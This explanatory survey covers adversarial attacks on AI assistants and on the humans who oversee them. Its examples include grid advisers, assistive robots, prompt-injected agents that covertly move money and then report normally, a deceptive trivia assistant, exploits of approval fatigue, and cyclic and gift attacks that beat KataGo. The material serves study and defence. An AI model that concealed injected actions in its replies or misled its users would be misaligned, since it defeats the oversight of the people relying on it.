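None of these attack studies included a human operator, so what would happen with one present can only be inferred from how each attack works. In the procedure Tjhay and colleagues describe, the operator sees a recommendation with its predicted effect and the agent's confidence. The operator can accept the recommendation, ask for an explanation, or look for another action, using a separate simulation if necessary.

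An operator with an independent view of the grid has a good chance of catching a bad recommendation caused by false readings. A line that shows zero on one screen and a normal flow on another is easy to spot, and a separate simulation would show that the proposed switch causes an overload. But if the operator's screens and simulator use the same false readings, the bad action will look right in every check. Changes of less than 10% to the readings are harder to notice, though they also did the least harm in this test.

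Approval doesn't protect against an action attack, because the attacker changes the command after the operator has approved it. The operator can only notice afterwards that the grid hasn't responded as expected. With five-minute steps and 15 minutes until an overloaded line disconnects, the operator has about three chances to notice. An attacker who also falsifies the readings can hide the change.

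When an attacker cuts a line, the operator will probably see it at once, but finding a good response in time is difficult. Marot and colleagues suggest that an operator needs about 35 minutes' warning before a failure to study the problem properly. In their competition, agents could send an alarm when they had little confidence in their own actions. Because an operator who gets too many alarms can't study them all, each alarm used up part of a limited attention budget, which allowed at most three in a row. But an operator who gets hardly any alarms may stop following the grid and be unprepared when one comes. An agent deceived by an attacker may also be confident in its mistake and send no alarm.

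Operator approval also doesn't protect against an attack that makes the assistant leave out a needed action. If the assistant recommends doing nothing while a line slowly overloads, or omits the best switching action from its list, the operator must find the problem unaided. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) lists over-reliance and loss of skill among the risks of such assistants, and both would make the problem harder to find. GridOptions reduces the danger somewhat by offering several plans and leaving every action to people, but the same paper notes that the tool still lacks a measure of its robustness.

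## Assistive robots and harmful movements by the person being helped

A grid operator can reject an assistant's advice, but a person having an itch on their arm scratched by a robot has only an instant to react to a bad movement. The robot also responds to how the person moves, so if they move in a way that was absent from its training, it may hit them, even if nobody has tampered with its sensors or motors.

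*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with a simulated robot arm that scratches an itch. The person sits beside the robot and has an itch in the middle of either the forearm or the upper arm, but the robot doesn't know which. A run lasts 100 steps, or about 15 seconds, and succeeds if the robot makes meaningful contact with the right spot for 25 of those steps. Contact with other parts of the body lowers the reward.

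### Assistance as a shared task

The formal model is a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, which extends the usual loop of observation and action to two agents. At each step the robot takes action a_R and the person takes a_H, and the next state depends on both. They share one reward, R(s, a_R, a_H). The robot observes its own joint angles, the positions of the person's joints and the contact forces, while the person feels their own joint angles and sees the tip of the robot arm.

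Part of the state is hidden from the robot, including where the itch is. During training, the simulator supplies the reward, so the robot can learn which responses work. With a real user, the robot gets no reward signal and has to infer the goal from the person's behaviour.

A simpler task from He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, shows how this inference works. A robot must move a person across a flat surface to a target that only the person knows. When the robot touches them, they push at a right angle to the direction of the target, so a push to the north means the target is to the east. A robot that has learned this rule can find the target from a single push. But someone who pushed in another direction would send the robot to the wrong place, even though all its sensor readings were correct.

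### Why a noise budget measures the wrong thing

A budget like the ε for the walking robots' sensor readings would limit how far each of the person's joints could deviate from the expected movement. He and colleagues object that the size of a deviation is a poor guide to whether a person would ever make it. For example, a robot might fail when several joints each shift by one degree in a combination that no human would produce, but work well when the person lifts their whole arm to show where it itches.

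Removing the limit on the person's movements doesn't help either. The project page for *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* describes a simulated person who could move in any way and learned to hide their arm. No robot could have reached the itch, so the failure isn't evidence about this robot in particular. The researchers were more worried by a small jerk of the arm that sent the robot spinning and flailing, because that could easily happen in daily use.

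The same problem arises in any shared task. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, trained unrestricted adversaries as partners in a game where two players earn points by collecting coins of the same colour. The adversaries collected no coins, and all seven agents in the test scored 0, including one that scored 0.98 with its usual partner. The attack therefore could not be used to tell good agents from bad ones.

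### The natural-adversarial frontier

He and colleagues therefore look for movements that are both harmful and human-looking. They start with a simulated person, whose policy is π, and a robot trained to help that person, whose policy is π_R. They then keep the robot fixed and train a new policy π′ for the person to maximise

−R(π_R, π′) − λ · D(π′, π)

Here R is the total reward that the robot and the person get together, D measures how much the new movements differ from the original ones, and λ sets the balance between the two. When λ is 0, the person does whatever hurts the robot's performance most, and when it is very large, they move almost exactly as before.

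The difference D comes from a *discriminator*, a second network that learns to tell the two policies apart by scoring the original person's movements −1 and the altered person's +1. A perfectly trained discriminator gives a movement the score (p′ − p)/(p′ + p), where p and p′ are the movement's probabilities under the original and altered policies. If the altered person makes a movement three times as often as the original, its score is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. D is the average of the squared scores, and the squared score for this movement is 0.25.

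Each trained policy for the person is a point on a graph. The horizontal axis is *naturalness*, the share of the policy's movements that the discriminator classifies as the original person's. The vertical axis is *adversarialness*, the robot's reward inverted and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reward of −200 or better gives 0, −800 gives 0.5, and −1,400 or worse gives 1. The *natural-adversarial frontier* joins the points that no other policy beats on both measures.

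The area under this curve (AUC) summarises it as one number, and lower is better. Suppose adversarialness is 1 at naturalness 0, 0.8 at naturalness 0.5, and 0.1 at naturalness 1. With straight lines between the points, the area is 0.675. If better training reduces the middle value to 0.3, the area falls to 0.425, even though the robot does no better with a completely natural or completely hostile partner. The area can be low even when one movement is dangerous, so He and colleagues advise looking at the whole curve as well.

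### How RIGID traces the curve

Their algorithm, RIGID, approximates the frontier in five steps:

1. Record 40 normal runs of the robot with the original simulated person, about ten minutes in total. These are the discriminator's examples of natural movement.
2. Choose six values of λ between 0.00001 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
3. For each value, train a policy for the person. The algorithm alternates between improving that policy with PPO and updating the discriminator to recognise the new movements.
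4. Plot the naturalness and adversarialness of each result. Find the interval of λ in which naturalness jumps the most, and choose six new values there.
5. After three rounds, join the outermost points.

The fourth step is necessary because the person's behaviour tends to change abruptly with λ. A slight increase may turn a wild swing into an ordinary reach, and evenly spaced values of λ would miss the behaviours in between. He and colleagues ran the search from three random starting points, which meant training 54 policies per robot and took 648 processor core-hours.

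### Results for four ways of training the robot

A robot trained in the ordinary way almost always succeeded with the simulated person it had trained with. RIGID still found many failures at naturalness values between 0.4 and 0.8. In some of the failures that He and colleagues illustrate, the robot hit the person's head.

He and colleagues compared this robot with three others. One used an approach from *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022), which trained game-playing agents against many opponents at once so that the agents couldn't overfit to one. In a game of laser tag, an attacker needed almost twice as much training to beat an agent that had faced 80 opponents as to beat one that had trained against itself. Attackers that kept training still won in the end, and the defence took 81 times as much computing for the same amount of training. He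 and colleagues used only three simulated people, all of whom wanted the robot to succeed, so although the robot learned to cope with varied behaviour, it didn't learn to cope with hostile behaviour.

Another robot used PALM, the method from the 2022 paper. PALM compresses the last four steps of the interaction into four numbers and learns to predict the person's next movement from them. The robot uses the same numbers to choose its own action. In the 2022 tests, PALM performed better than a standard recurrent network when the person's itch was in an unfamiliar place. It got 48% of the best achievable reward in the easiest version of the scratching task, against 25% for the recurrent network, and 25% in the hardest version, against 16%.

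For the last robot, He and colleagues trained the ordinary one further on failures that RIGID had found. They picked the most harmful policies with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8 and used them in 15% of the training runs.

| Training | Area under the curve (lower is better) | Success with natural partners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.630 | 100% |
| Three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
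| Fine-tuning on RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 100% |

Fine-tuning reduced the area by a quarter without reducing ordinary performance. Training with three people reduced it by only 7%, and the robot then failed with about one in six natural partners. PALM's area was larger than ordinary training's, although the text of the 2023 paper says that both existing methods improved on ordinary training. In 2022, He and colleagues had warned that PALM would probably fail with an adversarial person because it has no safe behaviour to fall back on. It may also be easier to mislead, since it relies more on what the person does.

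The gain from fine-tuning is more convincing than a gain against a fixed attacker would be, because RIGID trains new policies against each robot. But the same kind of search produced both the training examples and the test, which favours the fine-tuned robot. He and colleagues also acknowledge that the search is partly random, and they give no margin of error for the areas, so the difference between 0.630 and 0.584 could easily be noise.

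### Tests with ordinary users and an expert

Simulated people may move in ways that real people never would, so He and colleagues tested two of the ordinary robots with people in virtual reality. Eight novices watched three successful runs and then let the robot help them. One of the researchers, acting as an expert, then tried to cause a collision with the robot. Every movement by the novices and the expert fell below the frontier, which means that RIGID had found a movement at least as natural and more harmful. The expert also found the robot with the larger area easier to break, and simply extending an arm made it rotate out of control.

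The study shows that RIGID finds failures better than one informed person working by hand. The researchers also take their results as evidence that the frontier is exhaustive, meaning that it encloses every failure a person could produce, but tests with eight novices and one expert can't establish that. When they replaced the discriminator with a different statistical measure of naturalness, the search found failures that the original search had missed, which also counts against exhaustiveness.

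Another 15 people compared RIGID's movements with real users' movements that had the same naturalness score. They saw no large difference in how closely the two resembled the original simulated person. This supports the score as a measure of resemblance, but only to a simulated person. A real user with a tremor might get a low naturalness score for movements that are normal for them, and the curve would give too little weight to the failures that matter most to that user. The discriminator also evaluates each moment separately, so it can't detect a movement that is odd only in its timing.

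A wider range of simulated people could help with the first of these problems. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) provides 630 simulated partners for each of five care tasks, including scratching, feeding and tooth brushing. The partners differ in their disabilities and in how much force and speed they prefer. A robot trained with five partners who all cared strongly about speed did clearly worse with the other 625, mostly because it adapted badly to their preferences. The gap shrank a lot when the robot trained with more partners or with a random selection. None of these partners was trying to cause harm, so a robot that passes this test may still have the kind of failures RIGID finds.

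### Other limits on a simulated partner

Lauffer and colleagues stop a simulated adversary from sabotaging the task by requiring it to be rational, rather than requiring its movements to resemble recorded ones. Its behaviour must be the best response to at least one possible partner. In a cooking game, their adversary showed that an agent relied on its partner always walking clockwise around the kitchen. When the partner walked the other way, which is also sensible, the score fell from 240 to 4.6. The rationality requirement needs no human data, but it would also exclude clumsy or confused behaviour, which an assistive robot must be able to handle.

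In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) restrict the adversary to partners that a generative model can produce. The model learns from examples of cooperation and then stays fixed. The adversary looks for the partner with the largest *regret*, which is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. Suppose a helpful partner scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent, while a useless one scores 5 and 0. The regrets are 60 and 5, so the agent trains with the helpful partner and learns to cooperate with it. An adversary that only minimised the agent's score would choose the useless one. When the team tried such an adversary, it produced partners that stood still in a corner.

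In a study with 40 people, agents trained on regret scored 38% higher than the best earlier method in the more complicated of two kitchens. The difference in the simpler kitchen was not significant. This is better evidence of a benefit to real partners than the itch-scratching study, because He and colleagues didn't test their fine-tuned robot with people. However, the participants wanted to cooperate, and a bad move in a cooking game can't injure anyone.

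### Attackers who do not move naturally

The person being helped usually has little reason to provoke a robot arm next to their own body, so it is sensible to consider only natural movements when studying accidents. This limit also covers a malicious person who wants their movements to look innocent. But a bystander who grabs the person's arm or an attacker who tampers with the robot itself has no need to look natural. *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems* (2026) lists sensing, perception, control and the network connection among the points where an assistive robot can be attacked, and the frontier does not measure attacks on any of them.

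Even for hostile movements, the adversarialness score doesn't distinguish a useless robot from a dangerous one, because the reward falls both when the robot leaves the itch unscratched and when it hits the person. If someone hides their arm, the right response is to stop, but a robot that stops can still get a bad score. In a small follow-up study, five people tended to rate the more adversarial of two equally natural runs as more dangerous. But He and colleagues subtracted each run's success rating from its danger rating, so this result also mixes danger with failure to help. A separate count of harmful contacts would be more useful against a deliberate attacker.

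Recent experiments show that an attacker can make robot arms fail more often without moving the person being helped. The attacks target vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes a printed pattern, 18 centimetres square, that faced a real arm's camera and cut its success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), a textured ball three centimetres across lowered the success of two such models by 31% to 40% on average over 13 tasks.

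The pattern needn't look suspicious. Natural-looking patches in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) made a model fail every task in a standard benchmark when the attacker had full access to the model. Without that access, the robot failed 86% of tasks with simulated patches. It also failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one, so the attack itself accounts for perhaps half of the failures. The patch also made a real robot arm freeze while putting bread into a basket. The arm resumed when the researchers removed the patch and froze again when they put it back.

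Freezing a robot arm is mostly a nuisance, but an attacker can also try to injure someone. In *ANNIE* (2025), researchers attacked an arm that was supposed to cut an apple, and in 4 of 10 trials it turned its knife towards a nearby person and approached them. The researchers computed the attack on recorded camera images and replayed the resulting movements on the robot, so the trials don't show whether the attack would work on a live camera feed. None of these experiments tested a robot while it was helping a person, and an arm that has to touch its user has less room for error.

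Defences against such attacks are still only partly effective. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), fine-tuning on altered images reduces the failures that patches cause, while detectors miss some attacks and raise false alarms. Limits on force and speed help whatever the cause of a bad movement, whether a patch or an unexpected jerk of the user's arm. They would probably prevent the worst blows in the itch-scratching task. But a robot can respect both limits and still carry a cup to a place the attacker chose, and a knife can injure someone at low speed. An emergency stop can also be dangerous if the arm halts while holding a hot drink over someone who can't move away.

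## Whether people notice that their assistant has been manipulated

Many systems leave the final check to a person. A grid operator approves a switching action, a driver takes back the wheel, or a user approves an email before it is sent. The check stops an attack only if the person notices in time that something is wrong, and experiments suggest that people often don't.

### An assistant trained to mislead its team

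Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, put a malicious assistant into teams of three people. The 75 participants, all university students, played 25 rounds of a trivia game in 25 teams. In each round, players first answered a question alone. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the options, and divided "influence points" among the three players and the assistant. A team's score for the round was the share of its points that it had given to those with the right answer. Players saw the right answer at the end of each round.

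The students knew that they had to judge how reliable the assistant was, but not that it would try to mislead them. For ten rounds it was right 75% of the time. In the other 15 rounds, it chose each time whether to answer correctly. It agreed with the team member with the best record whenever that person was wrong, so that two apparently reliable sources gave the same wrong answer.

A wrong answer does damage only if people trust the assistant, and every wrong answer reduces that trust. The attacker therefore needs to predict how trust will change. Musaffar and colleagues tried two models of it. One came from psychology and gives the expected trust as

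(1 + w₁s) / (2 + w₁s + w₂f)

where s and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers so far, and w₁ and w₂ describe how strongly people react to each. With both weights at 1, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has a trust of 0.75, and one more error lowers it to 0.69. The other model was a small neural network that predicted the points from the players' recent results, and it was considerably more accurate. The attacker used one of these models to simulate the coming rounds, then picked the answer that would do the most damage overall.

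Under both attacks, teams scored less per round than they had in the first ten rounds. The drop was statistically significant for the 13 teams that faced the neural-network attacker (p < 0.01) but not for the 12 that faced the other attacker (p = 0.12). No team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. But tiredness can't explain why the neural-network attacker did significantly more damage than the other attacker over the same rounds.

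The teams gradually gave the assistant's answers fewer points, but only after the assistant had done them a lot of harm. They didn't learn which of their human teammates to trust.

Musaffar and colleagues also tested whether language models would judge the players better than the human teams did. Each model received replays of the human games, including the players' answers, track records and chat, and divided the points itself. The models didn't answer the questions because they probably knew the answers from training. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than the human teams, and GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly lower. The attack significantly reduced the scores of all four. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason step by step before they answer, lost the most, partly because their scores were higher without the attack.

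Musaffar and colleagues consider their attack "largely ineffective in real-world scenarios". The attacker has to know after every round who was right, and few real tasks give such clear and immediate results. But the teams in the study also relied on this feedback, learning to distrust the assistant because they saw the right answer each time. The researchers acknowledge that the harm could be greater where people don't get this feedback.

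### When an attack does the most harm

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that trust, reliance and timing belong in the threat model whenever a person can overrule an AI system. They searched 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt with human factors in any depth. When a person can overrule the AI, an attack must both fool the AI and get the person to accept its wrong output. Earlier research suggests that people rely on AI less when they are confident in their own judgement and more when they are short of time.

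In their model, a person's trust after each task is

α · (trust so far) + (1 − α) · (impression from the latest task)

The person follows the AI while their trust in it is above a threshold and otherwise decides alone. An attacker who strikes too often loses influence because the person stops following the AI.

Suppose a person has ten tasks and follows an AI's output on each, except that after each attack they decide alone for the next three tasks. Suppose also that the AI is normally wrong 20% of the time and the person 10%, and that an attacked output is always wrong. Without an attack, the person makes 2 wrong decisions on average. An attack on the last task raises this to 2.8. Attacking the last two tasks gives only 2.7, because the person is already deciding alone when the second attack comes. Attacking the first and last tasks gives 3.3, because the person is following the AI again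 by the last task.

Fan and colleagues' simulation of ten tasks showed the same pattern. Two attacks did the most harm, further attacks added no harm, and the best times to attack were the beginning and the end. However, no people took part, and the best timing depends on how quickly trust changes. The mathematical analysis assumes that the latest task counts most, while the simulation gives 80% of the weight to past trust. Attackers plausibly gain by spacing out their attacks, but the exact timing depends on the model's assumptions.

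The simulated person can also judge the AI's output on every task, whereas people who use an agent with tools may see only its final reply.

### Attacks that the final reply doesn't mention

In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) recorded a case in which a user asked an agent how much they had spent in March. An instruction hidden in the transaction records made the agent send money to the attacker. The agent then reported the total spending without mentioning the payment, which the paper calls a *covert success*. In another run with the same request, the agent told the user that it had changed their password, which is an *overt success*.

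The *covert success rate* is the share of all test runs in which the agent carries out the planted instruction without revealing this in its final reply. The overt success rate is the share in which the agent carries out the instruction and its final reply reveals this. The two rates add up to the usual attack success rate, which here means the share of all runs in which the agent carries out the instruction.

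Lee and colleagues tested four models on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools. The tests covered 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, with no defence and with each of five defences. GPT-4o judged whether each reply revealed the attack. In a check of 500 successful attacks, GPT-4o labelled 198 as covert, and human annotators labelled 201 as covert.

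An agent's report depends largely on what it does after the attacker's task. In 71% of overt successes with older attacks, the agent stopped after that task and described it in its reply. In 68% of covert ones, it returned to the user's task, then replied about that task. Lee and colleagues therefore designed an attack that also tells the agent to resume the user's request. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the covert success rate. The older attack shown is the one with the highest covert rate, and the Task Shield defence blocks tool calls that don't seem to serve the user's task.

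| Model | Older attack, no defence | New attack, no defence | New attack, Task Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% / 29.7% | 55.4% / 36.0% | 11.2% / 10.7% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 22.0% / 11.8% | 32.5% / 23.8% | 5.2% / 4.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% / 9.8% | 38.5% / 17.9% | 4.0% / 3.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 41.8% / 34.7% | 47.8% / 38.5% | 20.2% / 17.9% |

Task Shield prevented most attacks, but the few that still worked were harder to spot. The share of successful attacks that were covert rose from 47% to 74% on GPT-4o-mini, and also rose on the other three models. A user who has seen the defence catch several attacks may also be less suspicious of the next reply.

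The covert rate can overstate how well an attack stays hidden, because it is based only on the final reply. A user may later see the payment on a bank statement or notice that the answer is wrong. Under the new attack, Qwen3 completed the user's task correctly in only 35% of runs, compared with 90% without an attack. The rate can also understate the problem, since a user may not read a reply that does mention the attack. These models are also well behind the best current ones. Still, the problem extends beyond one benchmark. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper on a public competition, gives the example of an agent that hides an urgent email from its user and presents a normal-looking summary.

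### How often people notice

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people compromised assistants for everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering emails or planning a trip. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed how the assistant ranked the candidates. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

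Only 8.6% of people noticed that their assistant had been manipulated when the sole warning was a disclaimer at the start. The figure was 20.0% with a reminder beside every reply and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted their work. Of those with the disclaimer, 2.7% could say what had gone wrong. The differences between the warnings are less certain than they look, because the article describes three groups of about 100 people but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Every task also contained an attack, so the results don't show how many people would have been suspicious of an assistant that hadn't been manipulated. In the small study of illusory attacks, people thought something was wrong in about a third of the normal clips.

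The alerts helped most when the output was easy to check. For a cover letter, they raised the share of people who noticed from 6% to 40%. For a trip in which the assistant had inflated a competitor's price, the share rose only from 8% to 15%. Such an alert also requires software that recognises suspicious output.

People who missed the attack despite reminders or alerts often trusted the assistant more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. People who had felt sure they could spot problems did no better than the rest. People who distrusted the assistant during the task noticed the attack more often, 23% against 7%, but noticing it may have caused the distrust.

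Watching an agent while it works may help more than reading its reply. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised a web agent on pages with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people who did the tasks themselves for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for four, and less often for two. For preselected settings, the avoidance rate was 80% among supervisors and 33% among people who did the tasks themselves.

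The supervisors were still less aware of the manipulation, because they concentrated on the agent's actions and paid less attention to the rest of the page. They often avoided a trap by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected. This evidence is indirect, since nobody had hijacked the agent. An attacker could make each step look normal, which would remove the cue these people relied on.

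### Confirmation prompts and action logs

A confirmation prompt lets a person stop an action before it happens, but the action may look harmless on its own. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices, but a planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt contains no sign of a problem.

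*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study of such requests with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one of four types of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests. The first type gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's actions. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but gave the consequence in a single statement, for example that the file contained data from the full invoices.

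| Prompt | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Statement of consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

People with the simplest prompt approved more than half of the malicious requests. Those given more information approved considerably fewer, but took about twice as long per decision. The further gain from stating the consequence was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain, with a 95% range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Stating the consequence didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with or without it.

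The statement is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. When Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately, it recognised 89% of violations. If the monitor misses one, the user may get a reassuring summary of a harmful action.

Malicious requests are much rarer in practice than in this study. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are malicious and that people decide as they did with the best prompt. They would stop about 8 of the 10, but also reject about 140 harmless requests. Most users would probably start approving nearly everything instead.

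There is evidence that people already approve agents' actions without checking them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping checks when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Failures of human review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it deliberately.

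Asking for approval less often may therefore be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model in which each request tires the reviewer and makes careless approval more likely. The model has not yet been tested on human reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends regular breaks, changes of task, and fake bad requests that reveal when a reviewer has stopped paying attention. Airport security uses fake images of weapons in a similar way. There appears to be no controlled trial of these measures with people who supervise a compromised agent.

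### Calibrated trust and practice

Another common proposal is *calibrated trust*, which means relying on an assistant only as much as its accuracy justifies. No controlled trial appears to have tested this as a defence against an attacker either, and there is reason to doubt that it would be enough. An assistant's record helps users predict ordinary mistakes, which occur fairly regularly. But an attacker can leave 99 tasks alone and interfere with the hundredth, when the most money is at stake. A user who correctly believes that the assistant is right 99% of the time still doesn't know which answer to check.

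Users could instead decide what to check based on how much damage an error would do, regardless of the assistant's record. Practice with simulated attacks might also help. In the study by Li and colleagues, over 90% of those who noticed an attack after a reminder or alert said they would be more careful in future. The researchers didn't test whether these people caught more attacks later.

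## Go programs defended against strategies that exploit them

Someone who checks an assistant's work usually needs to know about as much as the assistant does. Go players can't check their programs this way, because the best programs play far better than any human, which is also why players use them. AI Sensei, a service that analyses its members' games, runs on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The coach in GoYomi's *9×9 Go with an AI coach* can use KataGo to grade a learner's moves. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, won a series against KataGo, the first such win by a human according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. But he received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.

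A defence should also be easy to build in Go. An opponent can't falsify what the program observes or override its moves, and has at most a few hundred legal moves each turn. The rules are exact, and there is no built-in conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit. Tseng, McLean and colleagues chose the game for these reasons in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

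### The game and how KataGo plays it

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. If the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both. The game ends when both players pass in a row. The player who controls more of the board wins, after White gets extra points for moving second. To prevent endless loops, most rule sets include a *superko* rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position.

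KataGo learns from the results of games it plays against itself, a method called *self-play*. Its neural network takes in a position, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore possible continuations. This exploration is measured in *visits*, and more visits make the program stronger. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network of December 2023 needs only 64 visits per move to play better than any human.

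### An opponent that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs

An *adversarial policy* is a way of playing that makes a particular opponent perform badly. In 2019, Adam Gleave and colleagues studied such policies in contests between simulated humanoids that had learned through self-play. The humanoids were less capable than people, so they may have been vulnerable because they lacked skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this explanation on KataGo.

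The attacker is a learned adversary, like those that attacked the walking robots. It can give KataGo's network any position and get the output, but it has no access to the weights. It plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, since otherwise it would learn to imitate KataGo. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it can plan to exploit mistakes that KataGo will make. Training starts against weaker opponents and moves on to stronger ones as the attacker's results improve.

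The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search, after training with just 0.13% of KataGo's compute. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained another attacker against the patched program. It discovered the *cyclic attack*, which works as follows:

1. The attacker places a small group where KataGo is likely to surround it.
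2. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside and gradually fills its liberties.
4. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late to save it.

Losing such a large group usually decides the game. With KataGo at 4,096 visits, where it plays far above human strength, the attacker won 97.3% of games against the ordinary program and 95.7% against the patched version, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Even at 10 million visits, KataGo lost 72% of its games against the attacker.

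The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. This shows that the attacker exploits a specific weakness and hasn't found a better way to play Go. The attack also works against other strong programs, and human experts have learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online guide to beating KataGo this way, describes a theory from KataGo's creator, David Wu. He suggests the network learned a method of counting liberties that works for groups that branch like a tree but fails for groups that form a loop. Such a method might, for example, count the same liberties again each time it goes round the loop.

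### Three definitions of robustness

A limit on the size of a change, such as the ε for sensor readings, makes no sense for an opponent who plays legal moves, so Tseng and colleagues use three other definitions of robustness.

A program is *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in its games and reliably and deliberately do much better. The definition assumes that an all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, so the person doesn't have to guess when the program will fail. Every defended program fails this test. In the cyclic attacks that Tseng and colleagues illustrate, an amateur who takes over from the program can capture the small group inside the ring before losing the ring.

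*Training-compute robustness* is the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games while using no more search per move than the defender. Nobody can measure this minimum exactly, because there may always be an untried attack that uses less compute, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit. For a 50% win rate, the limit is at most the compute used to train the defender, because a second program trained the same way would win half the games.

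*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as the program searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the program's results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the attacker, the program isn't good at using it to correct the mistake the attacker exploits.

### Training on positions from the attack

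From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players found other ring shapes. This method, which Tseng and colleagues call *positional adversarial training*, reduced the original attacker's win rate to 0%.

Further training of the attacker revived the attack. Tseng and colleagues report that a fine-tuned version of the original attacker won 92% of games using 8% as much compute as the defence, though they don't give the amount of search. Wang and colleagues had already fine-tuned the attacker to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's May 2023 network. By December 2023, KataGo had received more than three times as much training on attack positions, but Tseng and colleagues report that a further fine-tuned attacker won 65% of games at the same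 level of search.

Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker starting from an early version of the original attacker, from before it had discovered the cyclic attack. The new attacker learned a different strategy, the *gift attack*, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Its training used about 6% as much compute as KataGo's. In this attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return, but that would recreate an earlier position, so the superko rule forbids it. As a result, a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo's network receives a list of moves that superko forbids, but the rule so rarely matters that self-play probably gives the network little practice with it.

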